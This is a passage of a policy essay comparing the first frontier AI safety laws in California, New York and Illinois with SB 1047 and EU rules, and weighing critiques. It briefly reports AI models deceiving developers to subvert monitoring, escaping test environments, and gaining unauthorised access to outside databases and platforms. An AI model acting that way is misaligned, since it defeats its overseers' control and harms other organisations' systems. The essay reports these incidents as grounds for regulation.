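# Are the first AI safety laws enough, and what should the next ones include?

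## What the first frontier AI safety laws require

Frontier AI safety laws govern how companies develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. They address the risk of disasters involving mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Three American states have passed one. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it rewrote in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Each law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to the state. None lets the state stop a model because it is dangerous. Many supporters regard these statutes as a beginning, which is why a law built on disclosure and incident reporting is called a first-step law.

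The three laws define their main terms in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. This threshold is a proxy for capability. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the threshold to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

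These statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in a company's share value. An accident that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would therefore not meet this definition, and neither would a thousand small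 frauds that together cost a billion dollars, unless a court treated them as one incident.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was much stronger, but it did not become law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive fine-tuned versions of them (versions adjusted with further data).

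Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of that protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run, the model, and every derivative under the developer's control. The protocol had to describe when the developer would do so. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything much beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

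The copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, would have required developers to have a yearly audit by an independent firm from January 2026 and an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill defined an incident by increased risk, so the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) could qualify before anyone was harmed. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to ask customers whether they planned to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations.

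The vetoed California bill would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That liability rested on a duty to take reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, which makes a company pay for harm it caused by taking too little care. A court could have considered whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas under the later statutes the main question is whether the developer took the precautions it had announced.

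Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give people a "false sense of security" about how well the technology was under control, since smaller specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply the same stringent standards to a large model whether it was answering a trivial question, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. He did not dispute the danger or California's right to act alone, and he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe."

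Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does not seem to meet the objection about scope. The new law keeps the 10^26 threshold and replaces the cost test with a revenue test, which ties it at least as closely to size. It also makes no distinction between high-risk and routine uses. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation, and it directed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The main change between the two bills was how much they required of the companies they covered.

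After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended transparency, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out those recommendations.

### SB 53, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) centres on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer explains how it identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must write, publish, implement and comply with one. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and its response to incidents. Another is the risk from the company's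 internal use of a model, which may start well before release. This part must address the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the nearly final bill, acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore publish a lax framework and fully comply with it. But the statute does require the developer to "comply" with its own framework, so breaking the framework breaks the law. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

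Frontier developers must publish a second document, the transparency report, no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to satisfy the framework. Companies can use the system cards they already publish alongside new models if the cards contain the required information. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

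Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for models they use only in-house. Instead, large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

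Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

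Only the last of these can occur without injury or damage, so developers don't have to report most near misses, events that did little harm but could have done much more. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

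Two further provisions affect whether these documents can be trusted. The first bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large ones from misleading others about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The second protects whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

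If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a violation must rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

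Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act.

### What the legislature took out of SB 53

SB 53 became considerably weaker as it moved through the Assembly in the summer of 2025. The same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed amendments that would have required large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September that requirement had been removed. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties and disclose how far third parties were involved.

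The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The July bill would have made companies publish risk assessments of internal use, but these became the confidential summaries for Cal OES. According to the committee's September analysis, these and other changes responded to the concerns of opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill.

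Several less noticed changes to the bill may matter as much in practice. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to redefine by regulation who is covered, and the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations. The whistleblower rules no longer cover contractors. Theft of a model's weights, which was reportable in itself under the July version, now has to be reported only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The July definition of catastrophic risk covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, which would have made it easier to include the thousand small frauds. The law Newsom signed also omits the July bill's requirement that a company releasing a model despite a catastrophic risk publish its reasons.

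Some changes weakened the rules, but another strengthened them by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its law in two steps. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that changes a law after signature. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm briefing. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one written mostly in SB 53's wording.

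Summaries of the RAISE Act may describe an earlier version, so it helps to check which one they cover. According to CSIS, earlier versions would have required developers to withhold high-risk models and submit to outside review, and would have protected whistleblowers. The final law contains none of these provisions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the current text in the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

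New York went further than California on administration. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the law, and large developers will share its cost. Each must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power; the regulations it expressly authorises concern the recognition of equivalent federal reporting rules. Rulemaking power may be the most useful part of New York's law for someone drafting the next statute, because it lets an office fix some gaps without going back to the legislature.

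Illinois kept the template and restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's law-firm briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first such law to mandate independent outside audits. The briefing calls them audits "of frontier AI models", which is a little misleading. The statute, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. It does not require developers to hire outsiders for model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

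Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists whistleblower duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features. These duties set it apart from New York's law but are, if anything, less extensive than California's. The Act requires the same internal reporting channel as California but leaves out its special rules on burden of proof, legal fees and court orders.

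| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at accredited New York universities exempt | Same thresholds |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief |
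| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
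| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly independent compliance audit |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Responsible agency | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Who sues for the fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Filing and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years; share of running costs | Disclosure statement every year; share of running costs |
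| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| First annual state report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Some of these entries differ from secondary accounts. CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day reporting period, but the enacted text sets 72 hours. CSIS also gives January 2027 as the start date for SB 53. That law was signed in September 2025 and specifies no start date, so under California's default rule it took effect on January 1, 2026.

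From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer releasing a model to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. This gap is probably harmless for companies that also operate in California, which already requires one.

### The European regime

The European Union's 2024 AI Act came before the American laws and is designed differently. It sets light duties on technical documentation and copyright for most general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. This category begins at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office can also place smaller models in it, which partly addresses Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models.

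The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance. The Code is stricter than the state laws on several points. It calls for outside evaluation of models, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A single death is enough to trigger a report, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries.

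Under the timetable in the Act as passed, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August 2026, California's was the only state law in force, and its maximum penalty was $1 million per violation.

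### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared the three state laws with SB 1047, two pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the European Code, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. It found broad agreement on method. All nine have developers write a safety framework, publish at least some of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risks. All except Anthropic's proposal include security requirements, and all except the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act include whistleblower protection.

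The nine also differ on who has duties, which harms count and which models are covered. SB 1047 put duties on cloud providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. The American list of harms includes weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, and Europe adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Citing the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26 that only the European upper tier would cover. The count of three is probably too low because it relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute, whereas the American thresholds apply to the compute a developer has used or intends to use, including all later rounds of training.

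The agreement on method should reassure a legislator less than nine separate verdicts would, because CSIS attributes it to the same companies, academics and advocacy groups working on all of the texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Code. The shared core is also close to what leading developers were already doing voluntarily, and CSIS describes it as a minimum common denominator. It shows what industry and governments could both accept, which helps in drafting a bill that has to pass, but it is weak evidence that the measures are sufficient.

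Legislators dropped the provisions that would have constrained developers most. None of the newer state bills in the CSIS comparison requires a shutdown capability, and the final RAISE Act omits an earlier version's duty to withhold a model that is too dangerous. CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts moving quickly towards California's mild version once it was settled. Illinois doesn't fit this account neatly, since it adopted an audit duty about nine months after California had signed a law without one.

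## The arguments over whether these laws are enough

People who argue about these laws do not share a measure of success. Most of their arguments rest on one or more of four tests, though few of them spell the tests out:

- Coverage: the law reaches the models, companies and events that could lead to a catastrophe.
- Checking: someone outside a company can find out whether its claims are true.
- Conduct: companies act more safely than they would without the law.
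- Updating: the state can correct the law before it goes out of date.

A law can pass one test and fail another. New York's Act lets an office write new rules, which helps with updating, but it doesn't assign anyone to audit developers. Illinois requires audits, but auditors check a company largely against promises it wrote itself, so a company with a lax framework could pass. How much each test matters depends on what someone believes about the technology. A legislator who thinks nobody yet knows how to write good rules will care most about updating, and may accept weak checking for a few years. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a year will see little value in a law that mainly helps legislators write a better one later.

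### The case for starting with disclosure

AI companies hold much of the expertise that a regulator would need, and their technology changes faster than legislatures usually act. Early rules may therefore entrench policies that don't work, but delay may leave the public exposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a way to ease the dilemma, because companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check those claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

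Newsom's working group first outlined this "trust but verify" approach in its June 2025 report. Critics of SB 53 now quote the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent verification of companies' claims. SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Singer and colleagues largely accept this. They call the law a critical first step, and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

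Their report comes from people close to the policy. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, the office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves. Its writers' ties to the policy make it a good guide to what the law's designers intended, but a less independent assessment of whether the law works.

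Support also comes from groups that are usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 because experts have not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model. It favours collecting reports first and building rules around risks that have shown up in practice. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for the possible arrival of transformative AI, adds that reporting duties would give governments practice in collecting and analysing sensitive information about frontier systems.

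Reason Foundation attaches conditions to its support. It warns that the summaries of internal risk that large developers must regularly send Cal OES, even when nothing has changed, could become routine paperwork if the office doesn't analyse them. The foundation also worries about the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, because it estimates that improved methods double training efficiency roughly every 16 months. At that rate, a developer at the end of 2026 could use about a fifth as many operations to match a model that needed 10^26 in late 2023, and would fall outside the law. Older, less efficient models would still be covered. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had raised much the same objection to SB 1047.

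The case for disclosure therefore depends on whether the law produces evidence that legislators can use, and the early signs are poor. In *ASSURE Act*, the announcement of her bill to strengthen SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI platform Hugging Face, met the law's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. Bauer-Kahan is promoting a bill, and Cal OES's first annual report is not due until January 2027. But that report is unlikely to solve the problem, because the law's definitions leave out most near misses. The argument for learning before regulating supports a wider reporting duty than California's law imposes.

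### Why critics want more than disclosure

In November 2025 some people were proposing SB 53 as a model for federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, called it a good first step for transparency but said a national law would also need verification, minimum standards, a way to update the rules, and emergency powers. Newsom himself had said that the law "does a little, not enough."

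ARI pointed out that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but gives no one a systematic way to check whether they keep them. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion, which will probably reveal only egregious cases. ARI also objected that a company could comply with the law even if its framework promised almost nothing.

ARI also wrote that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. That is true unless the company has promised in its framework to act. The law therefore requires more of companies careful enough to make such promises than of careless ones.

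The level of government matters most when a law needs updating. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can return to SB 53 whenever it likes, but ARI noted that Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. A narrow law that is tolerable in California could therefore be a serious mistake at the federal level. Because of these delays, ARI wanted a federal agency with authority to adjust which developers and models the law covers and what developers must report.

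Part of this critique is now out of date. ARI considered the RAISE Act the better template because the version that New York's legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The final Act does not include that ban. Illinois has since partly addressed the complaint about verification with its compliance audits. But none of the three laws sets minimum safety standards or gives officials the power to act in an emergency.

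Two analyses from January 2026 argue more broadly that disclosure is the wrong tool for a danger of this size. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that companies must describe what they do but do not have to prove that it works. SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or require any specific tests, and it lets a developer release a model that has failed the developer's own evaluations. The maximum fine for a violation amounts to no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

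The Stanford analyses also score SB 53, but the scores carry less weight. The first gives the law an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles from a list of 37 for overseeing AI. Its companion, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, rates the law on ten principles and finds no more than partial alignment with any. The scores measure how well a statute about catastrophes fits a general checklist for responsible AI. One of the lowest is for data stewardship, partly because SB 53 doesn't cover intellectual property in training data, and a law could fix that without making a mass-casualty attack any less likely.

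Stanford Law School supports its scepticism with examples from other fields. Financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure alone does not solve a large problem. But because they leave out how much worse things would have been without disclosure, they are a stronger argument against relying on it alone than against requiring it.

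Federal securities law is a closer comparison. The law firm Akerman loosely likens the Illinois Act to it, since both make companies publish information and leave others to judge what they publish. But investors have their own money at stake, whereas most people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers or shareholders and have no purchase or investment to withdraw. Because securities law also requires independent accountants to audit public companies' yearly accounts, the comparison supports the Illinois law better than California's or New York's.

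Disclosure laws can also require the wrong information. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) examines the laws in California and the European Union that make developers summarise their training data. It argues that such mandates won't produce accountability while the practices and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. This criticism applies less to SB 53, because a framework has to explain how a company makes decisions about risk as well as what it has found. The company still largely decides how much that explanation reveals.

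Legislators chose disclosure partly because it was politically possible. Stanford Law School observes that it adds to a company's costs without threatening its business. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The uncertainty that defenders of the law describe is real, but it does not explain every omission. For example, legislators could have kept a duty to report stolen model weights without better evidence about AI.

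### Too much, or far too little

Many opponents of frontier AI laws dispute the coverage test because they think the laws regulate the wrong things. While an earlier version of the RAISE Act was in committee, an AEI commentary argued that the real danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lay in access to the materials, not in AI systems. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell 2026) calls for as much attention to the industries that apply AI as to frontier models. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that regulating how people use AI within a country is broadly feasible, but that structural constraints weaken the usual methods for regulating development at the global frontier.

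The argument about materials is strongest for the weapons it names. It is weak for cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, which the three laws also cover, because neither requires rare ingredients. Evidence for these two dangers has also grown. Singer and colleagues report that, since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Howell makes a good case for adding rules in particular industries, but a state could add them and keep its frontier law. Koonin's doubts about regulating development are a stronger objection to a power to halt training than to a duty to publish a plan.

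Other opponents would accept a law if its requirements were light. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns against heavy-handed federal rules but welcomes light-touch legislation that deals with the main concerns. That is close to Reason Foundation's view of SB 53. In Illinois the objections were mainly about audits. According to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, and Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, raised similar concerns. Curran's objection was fair, and it led legislators to improve the bill with amendments that specify who may carry out an audit.

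At the other extreme, some people think the pace of development is itself the problem. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists binding safety requirements among the state's priorities. A commenter called Raemon doubted in a reply that these would help much. Raemon expected the next few AI models to be safe, so the requirements would act only as a speed bump, and thought the real need was to slow training down. The worry is that if each model helps to build the next, every model could pass the assessment a law requires while the whole process moves too fast for people to understand or correct.

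Some Californian legislators have taken up this view. In *RTFB*, a reading of the bills introduced on December 7, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. Another bill, SB 27, would let the state limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, one of SB 27's sponsors, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he is very uncertain.

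This camp and the defenders of disclosure disagree largely about that date. Singer and colleagues also want California to respond to recursive self-improvement. Spending two years gathering evidence is reasonable for someone who expects to have five, but not for someone who expects to have one. Neither forecast can be tested in advance, and the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If Woodside is wrong, early limits would sacrifice some progress, but if he is right and the law only gathers evidence, the evidence would come too late.

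### Does a weak law lead to a stronger one?

Supporters of first-step laws often defend them by pointing to what they expect to come next. The opposing worry is that a weak law lets politicians claim to have dealt with a problem and gives opponents something to defend. One form of this worry is CSIS's "lock-in effect", in which other states copied California's mild version. Singer and colleagues also offer some support for it, since they expect California's early implementation choices to shape how the state manages risk for years.

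In the Illinois debate, the existence of two weak laws became an argument against a stronger third. One critic quoted by WTTW complained that the audit duty broke with the idea of "three states all following the same framework". NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts a more discouraging case in New York, where the legislature passed an audit requirement that was then dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

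Even so, states have moved quickly toward independent audits since SB 53. Illinois added its audit duty, and *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed bills on independent audits. One of them, SB 813, creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. Another, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. Moses stresses that neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor.

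On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up proposals for going further. The recommendations he released two months later included mandatory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation. On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, require risk assessments before internal use as well as release, and let Cal OES issue emergency orders.

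GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as an apparently coordinated set, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. That is a little generous, because earlier versions of the California and New York bills also included audits. Much of the progress since September 2025 has restored what legislators had already removed. AB 1 would likewise bring back several ideas from SB 1047. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law rather than a strong one.

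The stronger proposals followed the weak law, but this does not establish that the law produced them. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable politics a year earlier, and that events changed that. Newsroom America reports that Newsom's recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. Company politics had also shifted. NYU Stern describes a fierce industry campaign against the Illinois bill that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had endorsed the shared state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

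Bauer-Kahan, AB 1's sponsor, argues for the bill by citing how little SB 53 obliged companies to report. SB 53's defenders had predicted a different path, in which what the state learned from company reports would lead to the next law. SB 53 still seems to have helped, though more modestly. AB 1 amends the existing statute, so it inherits an agency, a set of definitions and a year's experience of what they miss. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25 operations, which is easier to write and explain than an entirely new bill. Passing the first law does not appear to have exhausted the political will for a second, at least in California, but AB 1 is still only a bill, and SB 1047 failed after passing both houses.

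Late starting dates are a more concrete danger. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have started audits in 2030. If that date had become law, anyone wanting audits sooner would have had to argue against a settled timetable. Illinois chose 2028, which suggests that 2030 was later than necessary. AB 1405's register doesn't start until 2029. Correcting such dates also takes time. Moses explains that a Californian bill ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of the legislature vote to treat it as urgent. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore start in January 2028, after the year in which Woodside thinks recursive self-improvement could begin. A draft bill in Congress, if passed, would also displace state rules on model development for three years.

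American drug law developed in the same way, but over a longer period. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely a labelling law. It banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines and made manufacturers declare certain dangerous ingredients, but it didn't require them to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred people. Federal officials could seize it only because the name was false, since an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, and in 1938 it required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

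This history shows that a labelling law can grow into a system of approval before sale. It also fits Mowshowitz's emphasis on events, because each time a disaster helped a struggling bill pass. Because of the 1906 Act, the country did have an agency that could trace and seize the elixir. But one country's history can't settle whether Congress would have acted sooner or later without that Act.

Analysts disagree about how far the comparison with medicines extends to AI. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, supports mandatory vetting of frontier models by citing the American tradition of regulating products before release. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* replies that "AI models are not drugs". That objection is about testing methods, so it matters less to the question of how laws develop. The scale of the harm is a bigger difference. Congress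 took 32 years to move from labels to safety evidence and another 24 to require proof of effectiveness. It had the chance to learn from the elixir because the deaths stopped once inspectors had recovered the bottles. The frontier laws exist because the legislators who wrote them fear accidents that a recall could not stop.

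## Do the laws make companies keep their safety promises?

The first AI safety laws are meant to change companies' behavior mainly by holding them to the promises in their own frontier AI frameworks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a copy of SB 53's penalty clause, lists four grounds for a fine: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. The fine depends on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million.

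The threat of a fine works only if a company's promise is specific enough that others can tell when it has been broken. The attorney general knows what to look for if a company promises to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a stated test, but would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to consider suitable safeguards. The law therefore makes specific promises riskier for a company than vague ones.

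Companies can also change their promises. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a changed framework before acting on it, so a developer could drop a safeguard on the day of a release and explain the change a month later. The next law could require public notice before any change that weakens a framework takes effect.

### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risk, and who makes and checks the decisions. Scores for each criterion run from 0 percent, when the framework doesn't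 mention the subject, to 100 percent. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

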